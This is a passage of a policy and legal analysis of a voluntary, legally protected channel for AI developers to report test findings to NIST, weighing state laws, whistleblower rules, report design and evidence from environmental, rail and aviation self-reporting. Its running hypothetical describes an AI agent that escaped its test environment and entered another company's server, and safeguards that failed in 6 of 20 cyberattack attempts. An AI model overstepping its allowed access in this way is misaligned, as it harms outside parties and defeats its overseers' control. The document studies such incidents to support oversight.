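NIST has no deadline, so the Illinois attorney general may have known about the entry for days by the time NIST staff open Developer A's report. California may also forward its copy to the federal government, so the FTC could receive the facts that NIST had promised not to pass on. A federal use bar would not prevent this, because the copy sent to California is not the protected report.

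It makes more sense to leave the state reports unprotected and keep them short. If Congress extended the bar to them, California would struggle to prove that a report was late or false. Developer A would give the states the date, the reasons and a plain account of the entry, and send NIST its explanation of why the agent escaped. The Kentucky Supreme Court made much the same distinction in *Kitchen*.

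A developer's reports to different agencies must agree. SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If Developer A told California that the agent "briefly contacted" a server and told NIST that it copied customer files, a prosecutor could ask which statement was false. One person at the company should check all the reports before they go out.

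### Whether a report to NIST can excuse a late one to California

Suppose instead that Developer A reports to NIST on day 10 and to California on day 20. The California report is five days late. The report to NIST does not excuse the delay, unless the state has already agreed to accept a federal standard in place of its own.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, the state treats it as complying as long as it does so. NIST can write a guidance document without waiting for Congress. The practices that NIST and its partners issued in October recommend notifying the government, but to qualify they would need reporting standards as strict as California's, presumably including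 a deadline.

Developer A would therefore need three things:

- the state had designated the federal standard;
- Developer A had declared that it would follow that standard; and
- the report on day 10 met the federal deadline.

A declaration on day 20 would probably come too late, since under the law the developer counts as complying only after it has made one. Declaring early is also risky, because under SB 53 a breach of the designated federal standard counts as a breach of California law. If the federal deadline were seven days, the report on day 10 would miss it and so breach both. Before relying on any of this, Developer A should check whether the state has designated a federal standard.

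New York has a similar provision but requires the developer to send the state a copy of the federal report at the same time. Developer A would avoid a second form but could end up worse off, because a detailed analysis written for NIST would also go to a state office that may forward it to the attorney general. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if the standard also requires independent audits of developers, so a purely voluntary channel at NIST would not qualify.

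SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A research agreement with NIST that forbade Developer A to tell anyone about the tests might create such a conflict. But confidentiality clauses usually allow disclosures that the law requires, in which case there is no conflict. NIST should keep that allowance in its agreements, because a contract written to defeat a state safety law would give California good reason to distrust the whole channel.

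The report to NIST could also hurt Developer A, because it records when the company knew. If the report described the entry on January 13 and California heard about it on February 3, the dates alone would suggest a violation. The draft clause would stop California from citing the report, but the state could get the same date from Developer A's internal messages. It is safer to treat the earliest state deadline as the deadline for every report.

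### Keep employees free to report

Employees are important to a voluntary channel because the company alone chooses what to send. If Developer A discarded 20 attempts, an engineer who ran them may be the only person outside management who can correct the figure. A second source can help even when the company has been honest. Wei and Heim cite a study of wildlife collisions with aircraft in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7%.

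The draft clause does not protect this engineer well enough, because it only bars Developer A from punishing an employee for contributing to a protected report, and she is contradicting one. Developer A might also argue that NIST's promise of confidentiality binds her, or that anything she tells a prosecutor is derivative use because she learned it while preparing the report. The statute should say that the protection restricts only what officials and litigants do with the report, and that an employee's own knowledge always counts as an independent source.

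California already protects some of these employees. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not retaliate against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, a responsible manager or a federal authority, which could include NIST. Once an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois has similar rules for retaliation and internal reports. But the danger must involve a catastrophic risk, and a misleading figure such as "6 of 20" might not qualify.

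A federal bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would go further. It went to the Senate's health and labor committee on May 15, 2025, with bipartisan support, and was still there in July 2026, according to the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

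The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law or substantial dangers connected with AI. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill meets most of the standards for a strong whistleblower law. An employee who won her case could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay, plus interest. Companies could not enforce nondisclosure agreements against people for making protected reports.

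They also found gaps in the bill that matter for this channel. It does not cover violations of state law, so an engineer who revealed that Developer A had missed California's deadline would have to rely on state protection. To report a danger, she would have to show that the company had failed to "appropriately respond", and Developer A could cite its report to NIST as a response. Researchers at outside testing organizations would often have no protection against the developer, because they do not work for it. Gitau and colleagues recommend covering anyone who has access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement.

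The bill may also leave out NIST. According to Gitau and colleagues, its list of recipients includes the Attorney General, members of Congress, and regulatory or law enforcement agencies. NIST is neither a regulator nor a law enforcement agency, so an engineer who told it about the 20 discarded attempts might have less protection than one who told the FBI. Congress could fix this by adding the receiving body to the list.

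Broad whistleblower rights let an unhappy engineer give a prosecutor the same facts her company reports through the channel, but she could do that before the channel existed. Developers may still object that these rights undo the protection they were promised. Congress can reduce the risk of careless leaks by protecting only disclosures to officials and responsible managers, and leaving disclosures to the press to other laws. If Congress let a company silence the engineer by filing with NIST first, developers with something to hide would have the strongest reason to file.

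## Decide what is reported and what is done with it

Legal protection achieves little if NIST's staff cannot tell what a report means. A result of "6 of 20" could come from a finished model or a half-trained one, tested for an afternoon or a month. The channel needs an agreed reporting form, and developers need to know when to file it and where it will go.

### What a usable report contains

The report should identify the exact version of the model, because developers keep training a model and adjusting its filters until release. It should also state which safeguards were on, because a test without safeguards measures what the model can do, while a test with them measures how often a user could get it to help. CAISI often tests models with reduced safeguards, so its result on a task might be 18 of 20 when the developer's result with safeguards on is much lower, and both could be right.

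"Success" also needs a definition. A successful attempt is a bad result for the developer, and can mean either that the model agreed to help or that the attack worked. Developer A counts an attempt as a success if the model went ahead with the task instead of refusing.

A test's result also depends on the testers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists details that developers could report about biological tests, including the size and skills of the team and any special tools or extra training the model received. Reports on cyber tests need the same details.

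Readers also need to know what kind of test was run. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) separates narrow tasks, which check one skill, from cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a long, multi-step attack. A good score on narrow tasks doesn't prove that a model can carry out a whole attack.

Finally, the developer should report the test's weaknesses. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a high score on a public benchmark may partly reflect memorization.

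If Developer A finds its problem on January 11, 2027, and plans to release the model on February 8, its report might look like this:

| Item | Developer A's entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version of January 8, after safety training |
| Test | One task: break into a simulated company network and copy a file |
| Setup | Agent with a command line, two hours per attempt |
| Safeguards | Refusal training and output filter on, account monitoring off |
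| Testers | Two security engineers, three days, handwritten prompts |
| Attempts | 20 made, none excluded |
| Successes | 6 (the model went ahead with the task) |
| Rate | 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 52% |
| Known flaws in the test | Only one task; five prompts, each tried four times; gaps in the block on internet access |
| Unexpected behavior | In attempt 14, the agent entered another company's server; Developer A told the owner on January 11 |
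| Planned fixes | Close the network before any more agent tests; retrain the filter by January 22; repeat the test with 200 attempts by January 29 |

The last row carries a legal risk. Without a privilege like the one in the draft clause, a plaintiff could ask why Developer A missed a date it set for itself. But NIST needs the row to judge whether a release on February 8 makes sense.

The interval in the form comes from Wilson's method, which finds the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

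[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.3 and n = 20, Wilson's formula gives 0.332 ± 0.187, or about 15% to 52%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 10% to 50%, but it fails when testers see no successes, because the interval is then zero to zero. Wilson's upper limit for 0 successes in 20 attempts is 16%, so a developer that reports such a result has not shown that its safeguard holds.

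More attempts narrow the range. With 60 successes in 200 attempts, the range would be 24% to 37%. The number of attempts matters most after a fix. If Developer A repeated only 20 attempts and saw 2 successes, that would be weak evidence that the new filter worked. Even if the filter had changed nothing, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 24% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

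These calculations assume the attempts are independent. Developer A tried five prompts four times each, and if one prompt produced most of the successes, the real uncertainty is greater than the calculated interval.

### What should trigger a report

A rule that requires a report on every major model is the easiest to check, because releases are public. It also makes reporting routine, so filing doesn't look like an admission that something went wrong. However, it misses models used only internally and minor updates that weaken a safeguard. If the report is due at release, Developer A could hold its finding for four weeks, leaving nobody time to prepare.

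A capability threshold would spare NIST many reports of little interest. But it misses safeguard failures and stray agents in models that fall below it, and it relies on noisy measurements. Suppose a report is due when the success rate reaches 40%. Developer A measured 30%, or 6 successes in 20 attempts, so it would not have to file. Yet a model with a true rate of 40% would score that low about a quarter of the time. A company close to the threshold might also choose to test less thoroughly.

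One remedy, which would reward careful testing, is to apply the threshold to the upper limit of the interval. Developer A's upper limit is 52%, so it would have to file a report or run more attempts. If it then got 60 successes in 200 attempts, the upper limit would fall to 37% and no report would be due.

A rule that covers any surprising result would include the server entry, which no benchmark was designed to find, but not dangers that everyone expected. If the engineers had predicted that their next model would be much better at virology, a frightening score would not surprise them. Managers who wanted to avoid filing could also claim afterwards that they had expected the result.

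Vague reporting triggers can lead companies to report too much or too little. For *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts, many of whom thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. The researchers warn that companies may report too much if they fear liability for silence, and too little if they doubt that legal protections cover a particular report.

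The best rule is probably for developers to file a short report on every major model at least 30 days before release, and another within a few days of any event on a published list. That list should include an agent acting outside its test and a capability estimate whose interval reaches the threshold. NIST cannot fine voluntary participants for filing late, but it could publish the names of the developers that file on time.

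### What developers have promised

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found two pledges to notify government, both of which depended on capability thresholds. In one, Anthropic pledged to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" when a model needed stronger protections than the second safety level. It did not specify which entity, set a deadline or list what the notice would contain. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the 2025 wording may no longer apply.

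Such a pledge also becomes less informative over time. Anthropic first applied the stronger protections to a new model in May 2025. Once every flagship model needs them, officials will learn little more from the notice than that a release is coming.

Google DeepMind's pledge had more conditions. A model had to reach one of the company's critical capability levels and pose an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Google DeepMind would assess this itself, and a company that trusts its safeguards may conclude that it has no unmitigated risk to report.

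Neither pledge fits Developer A's findings well. Under Anthropic's wording, the model's capability would trigger a notice however often its safeguards failed. Under Google DeepMind's wording, the 6 safeguard failures would be evidence of an unmitigated risk, but Developer A could plan a fix before release and decide that the risk was gone. The server entry would trigger a notice under either pledge only if it changed Developer A's view of what the model can do.

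OpenAI described its incident response plans instead of making a pledge. These include the ability to withdraw a model update worldwide, which a company can do without telling any official. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had arranged 24-hour contacts with government agencies for particular risks, such as biological and cyber threats. That is more practical than a promise to notify an unnamed "entity", though it is Z.ai's own account of its arrangements.

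### Two published designs

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed that developers sort their information by who needs it. Details of a model's training and planned uses would go only to government. Test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to other participating developers and to independent experts. Developer A's rivals would therefore learn about the 6 failures, the server entry and the new filter, but not about the data and methods used to build the model. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, since a technique for making a model safer may also make it more capable.

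Under their principle of reciprocity, only developers that contribute information would receive any. Developers could also pay money into a fund before joining and get it back gradually if they took part in good faith. This would ease the worry that a company would expose its weaknesses while its competitors stayed quiet.

The design is weaker on legal risk. Kolt and colleagues recognize that a duty to disclose tests may discourage companies from testing rigorously, and they recommend liability safe harbors. But they put those safe harbors in the version of the scheme backed by regulation, so a developer that joined the voluntary version would not have them. They also name the FTC and the Bureau of Industry and Security as relevant government actors, and Developer A's lawyers would want neither agency to see its report.

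O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed adapting a cybersecurity practice to AI. A researcher who discovers a software flaw normally tells the maker privately, so that the maker can fix it before criminals learn of it. Under the proposal, "finders", such as developers and outside testers, report a dangerous capability to a "coordinator", preferably inside the government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders", who can reduce the harm.

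The defenders are often outside the AI industry, because a dangerous capability cannot always be repaired like a software flaw, and another company may soon build a model with the same capability. If a model can help design a pathogen, for example, the health department and the companies that make DNA to order may need to act before a similar model becomes widely available. The proposal aims to give them as much time as possible by keeping both the news and the model from spreading.

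In their hypothetical cyber case, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who informs CISA. CISA checks the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then work with the developer to fix such weaknesses, using the model to find them. A year later, an adversary builds a similar model but achieves almost nothing with it.

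That ending generously assumes that the developer reports at once, CISA has the skill to verify the finding, and the owners of power plants and water systems make their repairs within a year. The idea still helps in deciding which reports are urgent. A report of Developer A's 6 successes on the cyberattack task is urgent if no other model can do the task, because each day of delay shortens defenders' head start, but it gives them no head start if several public models already can.

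Governments and companies have since taken up parts of both designs, though there is no public evidence that the proposals caused this. The 2023 reporting duty that both groups built on ended when the order was revoked. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement resembles the exchange between developers that Kolt and colleagues wanted, but only companies have signed it, and the Future of Life Institute described the details of how it works as unclear.

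The incident practices of October 2026 come closest to naming a coordinator. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies asked organizations to share near misses and incidents like the server entry with both CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The agencies also recommended preserving the model and test environment as far as an investigation requires, which Developer A should do before it changes anything.

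Congress has considered bills that cover parts of this system. *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Lofgren, 2026) lists an AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act among ten bills before the House science committee on June 25. Another was the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's role into law, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

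### After the report arrives

Suppose Developer A files a report on Wednesday, January 13. NIST should give the report a number and store the full log on a computer with no internet connection. A few named analysts would open the log, while their managers would see a summary without the prompts. The system would record every reader, which would help if a prosecutor later had to prove that an investigation began from a source other than the report. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could also share dangerous details with only some of the participating agencies.

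An official then has to decide whether to classify anything. Classification would restrict the log to people with clearances, but it could prevent Developer A's engineers from reading NIST's analysis of their model. Under Executive Order 13526, the government may classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so the original log in Developer A's files would normally stay unclassified. NIST should classify as little as it can and write an unclassified version of its analysis for the developer.

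Next, NIST's analysts should refer the findings to any defenders who can act on them. Suppose that in 2 of the 6 successful attempts, the model used an unknown flaw in a common file-transfer program. The program's maker needs the details of the flaw to fix it, and CISA may need to warn hospitals that use the program. Neither needs Developer A's name or its failure rate, so the analysts should write a separate notice instead of forwarding the report. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an agreed scale for sorting reports by urgency, based on an existing one for software flaws.

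Developer A also needs a reply. If NIST repeated the task and replied by January 27, the company would have 12 days to improve its filter before release. Developers will lose interest in reporting their findings if they get nothing back.

Britain seems to do better here. Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. This evidence is indirect, since CAISI may have given feedback that the companies did not publish. Still, a developer choosing where to send a difficult result would notice the difference.

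Other developers should hear about any weakness that their models might share. NIST could describe the type of prompt that worked and supply a test for it without copying Developer A's log. It makes sense to limit detailed findings to companies that share their own, but urgent warnings should go to every developer NIST can trust to keep them secure, because the customers of a company that never joined are also at risk. NIST also has to weigh the risk that an early warning might leak before Developer A has fixed its filter against the risk of leaving everyone else exposed while it waits.

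The public should get a summary once the immediate danger has passed. California law may in any case require Developer A to publish a summary of its risk assessments by February 8. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the Chinese model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. A comparison like this gives readers a rough idea of the danger without showing anyone how to carry out an attack.

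### Why removing the name protects little

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among thousands, but the AI channel might have five regular users. Suppose NIST publishes a notice in March that, four weeks before a release, one developer's safeguards failed in 30% of attempts at a cyberattack task. A reader who knew nothing else would have a one in five chance of guessing the company.

Release dates are public, however. If only two of the five companies released a major model in February, a reader's chance of guessing the right company rises to one in two. If only one of those models can operate a command line, the reader can identify the company. A rival among the five has better odds from the start because it can rule itself out.

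NIST could omit the release date and publish once a year. A reader who knew only the year would again have a one-in-five chance of guessing the company, unless another detail identified it. But a warning that arrives a year late is no use to a hospital, and other developers would learn very little from a summary with every revealing detail removed.

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may infer a developer's identity from the tests. They would use anonymous reports mainly for other developers and outside experts, and give trusted officials the developer's name. Officials need the name so they can send the company feedback.

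Developer A should assume that competitors and journalists will identify it. NIST could at least let the company check a public summary for errors and add a response, but not veto publication.

### The halt in CAISI's public reports

Before June 2026, CAISI regularly published its findings on particular models. In November 2025, for example, it concluded in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* that the model was the most capable from China but still behind the leading American ones. In late 2024, under its original name, it had also published the results of tests it ran with Britain on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

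In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented Executive Order 14409. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, names Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, as one of those officials. Its anonymous sources also said the White House had ordered the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI removed while officials completed the order. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally.

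The need to implement an order explains the timing, but not how publication would have done harm. The administration could have made a reasonable security case, because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills may help an attacker choose a tool. Some officials instead saw a struggle for control, and told the newspaper that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. A White House spokeswoman replied that the entire administration was working closely together.

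The halt was only partial. CAISI finished its report on GLM-5.2 on July 8, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed later that month. Both concern Chinese models, and no similar assessment of an American model appears to have become public since the June instruction.

In the Kimi K3 assessment, the two institutes reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Developer A would want NIST to keep this kind of finding private. CAISI may have a fair reason to treat the companies differently, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without promising its maker confidentiality. But if a government publishes only foreign companies' safeguard failures, people will suspect it of protecting its own industry.

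On August 3, five Democratic senators asked how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they wanted an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary. This format would also suit a reporting channel, because it stops officials from withholding a whole answer when only part of it is classified.

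Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on August 13 to ask for the specific justification for blocking CAISI's reports. He also objected that the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI Action Plan directed it to study them and publish evaluations "as appropriate". He set a deadline of September 1, and no reply appears to be public.

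According to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), Representative Zoe Lofgren complained in October that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, though her complaint was not specifically about CAISI. As members of the minority party, she and Khanna can write letters but normally cannot issue subpoenas on their own.

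In September, ten House members from both parties told House leaders that the country could not depend on companies' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They were criticizing the companies' disclosures, not CAISI's silence, but the halt leaves the public more dependent on those disclosures.

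The US center for AI safety seems to have stopped publishing its own assessments of named models. By November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. That is slightly too broad, because NIST released its draft guidance on measuring uplift later that month, and Scale had published results from the chemistry benchmark it built with the center.

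ABC News compared this with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. Publishing model tests carries a risk that crash ratings don't, because a description of a working attack on a model helps attackers. But NIST could publish an overall judgment and withhold the prompts. UK AISI continued to publish cyber results in July, releasing its findings on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

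Halting publication does little for Developer A, because an unpublished report can still reach a prosecutor or an export-control official. It also removes the public's main way of checking whether CAISSI acts on what developers tell it.

Congress could protect a developer's report while requiring NIST to publish its own conclusions. A statute might require a short assessment from NIST within 60 days of each major release, omitting prompts and unrepaired flaws. An official who wanted to withhold an assessment would have to give the responsible committees a written reason.

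## Check whether protection brings more reports and more safety

The protections in the draft clause can deprive the FTC of its best evidence and an injured person of a useful exhibit. They are worth having only if they lead developers to report more, someone learns from the reports, and fewer accidents follow. Most research on other industries measures only one or two of these outcomes.

### When a report costs less than silence

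Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modeled a person who has done something harmful and can either confess or keep quiet. Someone who confesses pays a certain penalty, r. Someone who keeps quiet pays a larger penalty, s, but only if the authorities find out, which happens with probability p. A person who cares only about the expected cost will confess if

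r ≤ p × s.

Suppose Developer A's lawyers apply this to the server entry (the figures are invented). If the company keeps quiet, the entry has a 10% chance of coming to light and costing it $50 million in penalties, damages and lost business. An unprotected report raises the chance of a loss to 20%, because officials now know where to look, but reduces the loss to $40 million, because the company came forward. A use bar cuts the chance of a loss after reporting from 20% to 2%.

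| Situation | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of a report | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10% × $50 million = $5 million | 20% × $40 million = $8 million | Silence |
| Use bar | $5 million | 2% × $40 million = $0.8 million | Report |
| Use bar, but only a 1% chance of discovery | 1% × $50 million = $0.5 million | $0.8 million | Silence |
| Use bar, but the report delays the launch by three days at $2 million a day | $5 million | $0.8 million + $6 million = $6.8 million | Silence |
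| Use bar, but others may still discover the entry on their own | $5 million | (10% + 2%) × $40 million = $4.8 million | Report, barely |

With a use bar, reporting is cheaper than staying silent if the chance of discovery is above 1.6% ($0.8 million divided by $50 million). The chance is probably above that for the server entry, because the server's owner has its own logs, but it may not be for a safeguard failure that only three engineers know about.

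A launch delay can easily outweigh the legal risk. With the use bar, reporting costs $4.2 million less than staying silent, but a three-day delay more than cancels that saving. No legal protection covers the cost of a delay, and sometimes none should, because a serious finding may warrant one.

The last row of the table is probably the most realistic, because a use bar covers only the report, and other people can still find the same facts. Developer A still gains a little by reporting, but only because coming forward reduces its loss from $50 million to $40 million. Without that discount, reporting would carry a 12% chance of losing $50 million, an expected cost of $6 million, and silence would be cheaper. A use bar therefore removes a reason to stay silent but doesn't give the developer a reason to report. The FAA gives pilots such a reason by waiving sanctions, even when the agency learns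 of a violation from another source.

Protection can also be too generous. In Kaplow and Shavell's best scheme, a person who confesses pays about the average cost of staying silent ($5 million here), so nobody gains by causing harm and then confessing. If a report reduced the cost to $0.8 million, Developer A would have no financial reason to spend $2 million on a better-sealed test network. This is another argument for letting the server's owner sue. The objection is weaker for the 6 safeguard failures, since failing a test harms nobody and an early warning may prevent harm.

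In the model, society benefits partly because officials don't have to look for people who have already confessed. If the FBI is trying to find out who entered the server, Developer A's report ends the search. But NIST would keep testing major AI models whether or not developers reported, so the channel would save it little work, and the benefit would have to come from what NIST learns from the reports.

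Kaplow and Shavell suggested several reasons why people stay silent in practice. The discount for confessing may be too small, some people underestimate their chance of being caught, and others know the chance is low. Some don't realize they have broken a rule.

A company decides how hard to look for problems before it decides whether to report them, so a developer that fears its test records could be used against it can also run fewer tests. The economist Alexander Pfaff and the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico studied this earlier decision in *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000). One of their solutions was to reduce a company's fine to the extent that the regulator had relied on the company's own audit to detect the violation. The company would then lose nothing by looking for violations, whether or not it reported them.

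### What companies disclosed about pollution

The best evidence on whether companies report their own failings comes from environmental law. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces fines for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. One part of an EPA fine punishes the seriousness of the violation, and the other takes back the money the company saved by breaking the law. The EPA waives the whole punitive part if a systematic audit found the violation, the company disclosed it within 21 days and fixed it within 60, and certain other conditions are met. It still collects the savings. Repeated violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify.

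The EPA cited the number of disclosures as proof of success. By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) coded 137 disclosure cases from 1994 to 1999, with about 3,400 violations, and compared them with violations the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement.

| | Audit Policy | Ordinary enforcement |
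|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any Audit Policy discount | $5,674 | $17,800 in agency cases, $527,236 in court cases |

One company, GTE, accounted for 600 of the disclosed violations. In 511 of them, it had failed to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at its telephone sites. Local firefighters should know about such batteries, but an inspector looking for pollution would have looked for other violations first.

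The structure of the fines may explain part of the pattern. Suppose the EPA waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that disclose, and that part is a share x of the total fine F. If the chance of detection is p, a company that discloses pays F(1 − x), while one that stays silent expects to pay pF, so disclosure is cheaper only if x is greater than 1 − p. With a 10% chance of detection, the EPA would have to waive more than 90% of the fine. Paperwork violations often pass this threshold because they save a company very little money. GTE avoided a $2.38 million punitive fine, which was 98% of its total, and paid back about $52,000 in savings. A factory that had put off buying expensive pollution equipment would have received a much smaller discount.

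Pfaff and Sanchirico also offered other explanations. Paperwork violations may be cheaper to find. Some companies may have reported small violations to distract the EPA from large ones. Disclosing illegal emissions can also invite private lawsuits, while a corrected reporting violation generally cannot support one. They could not tell from their data which explanation was right. The records also lacked fines for about half of the ordinary enforcement cases. Nobody knows how many companies audited themselves and fixed what they found without telling anyone, and those fixes would count as a success for the environment.

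An AI channel could easily develop the same pattern. Developer A might send NIST benchmark scores every month and never mention the server entry, and NIST's annual count of reports would still look excellent.

Inspections seem to encourage disclosure. Earlier research by Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations after a recent inspection or enforcement action, or when the EPA had singled them out for attention. One analysis found no such link, but the idea fits the model, because a company that expects an inspection has less to gain from silence.

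State laws allow a rough comparison of privilege and immunity. By 2000, 21 states had adopted some form of audit privilege, according to *Environmental Self-Auditing*, and some also gave companies immunity for violations they disclosed. The available evidence suggests that immunity encouraged disclosure somewhat, but there is no evidence that privilege did. This weakens the case for the draft clause, which includes a privilege but deliberately omits immunity for harm. However, the clause differs from a privilege alone because its use bar, which stops officials from punishing a developer on the basis of its report, has some of the effect of immunity.

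### Whether the companies that disclosed became cleaner

Nearly 3,500 facilities made disclosures under the Audit Policy between 1997 and 2003. In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2007) examined their Clean Air Act records and found that regulators inspected them less often after they disclosed, especially if they had complied well in the past. The facilities' compliance also improved.

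Better compliance records are ambiguous evidence of safety, because inspectors who visit less often find fewer violations. Toffel and Short also raised the possibility that inspectors might go easier on a company that had come forward. Pollution is a better measure. In a later version of their paper, Toffel and Short found that disclosing facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found strong evidence of this among facilities with clean past records, but none among those with a troubled history.

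In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, the journal version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that the disclosing firms had earned their lighter inspections. That may be right on average, but companies chose whether to disclose, and one that had just hired a good environmental manager might both disclose and pollute less. Research on hazardous-waste generators in Michigan found that audits had no significant effect on long-term compliance with a different law.

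The difference between AI developers with good and bad past records matters more to NIST than the average across developers. If a developer with a history of uncontrolled agents starts sending in reports, officials should not treat the reports alone as a reason to test its models less.

### The railroad pilots

The railroads' Confidential Close Call Reporting System comes closest to a trial of confidential reporting that measured accidents. It began as a pilot program in 2007 and became a regular safety initiative in 2014, and the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) describes it as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. For example, a train driver who passes a stop signal without hitting anything can report it without fear of discipline. NASA handles the reports, as it does for aircraft pilots.

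Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak took part in the original demonstration. The Federal Railroad Administration had evaluators follow each railroad for five years, using interviews and program data with identifying details removed. In early results, the number of rail cars moved between incidents rose by 31% after corrective actions, according to Progressive Railroading's *USDOT notes close call reporting system, R&D strides in rail industry* (2012). That is equivalent to about 24% fewer incidents per car. Safety+Health's *'Close call' reporting system improves safety for railroads* reported a drop in derailments of about 15% at one of the four railroads, along with better results on all nine measures of safety culture in an employee survey.

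The final results were more mixed. Safety culture improved at all four sites and derailments fell at three, but injuries fell at only one. Disciplinary hearings became less common at two.

These results cannot show how much of the effect came from protecting the people who report. In the version the Federal Railroad Administration tested, teams of workers, managers and federal officials also looked for the root causes of close calls, proposed corrections, tracked the results and told employees what had changed. A railroad that did all this without promising confidentiality might also have had fewer derailments, though it would probably have heard about fewer close calls.

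Few other railroads joined the program despite good results at the pilot sites. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railroads had joined, citing a 2022 government audit, and that some withdrew because they thought the program was ineffective. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration*, which covers a newer pilot at one of the largest railroads, describes how the program was set up and includes useful advice for other railroads, but does not show whether accidents fell.

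### Aviation, hospitals and cyber threats

Supporters of non-punitive reporting cite NASA's aviation system more than any other, but there is little evidence that it prevents accidents. Wei and Heim say it has received more than 2 million reports and has revealed hazards that other sources missed. But Toffel and Short quote a 2004 finding by Congress's audit office that the FAA and NASA had no formal national program to measure the system's overall effectiveness.

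The risk of death on US commercial flights fell 83% between 1998 and 2008. A joint team of government and industry experts, which drew partly on voluntary reports, claims credit for the fall. But airlines also installed better warning systems in those years, and NASA had already been collecting reports for two decades. The millions of reports very likely prevented some accidents, but nobody can say how much of the improvement they caused.

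The evidence on hospitals is mostly opinion. In a 2019 survey by the federal health department's inspector general, 59% of general hospitals said they worked with a patient safety organization, which receives protected reports under the patient safety act. Nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable, and 80% said its feedback had helped prevent future events. They may be right, but they have some reason to think well of a service they pay for, and the survey did not count injured patients.

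Wei and Heim also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from discovery. This supports an evidentiary privilege, but what doctors say they would do is weaker evidence than the apparent effects of the state environmental laws.

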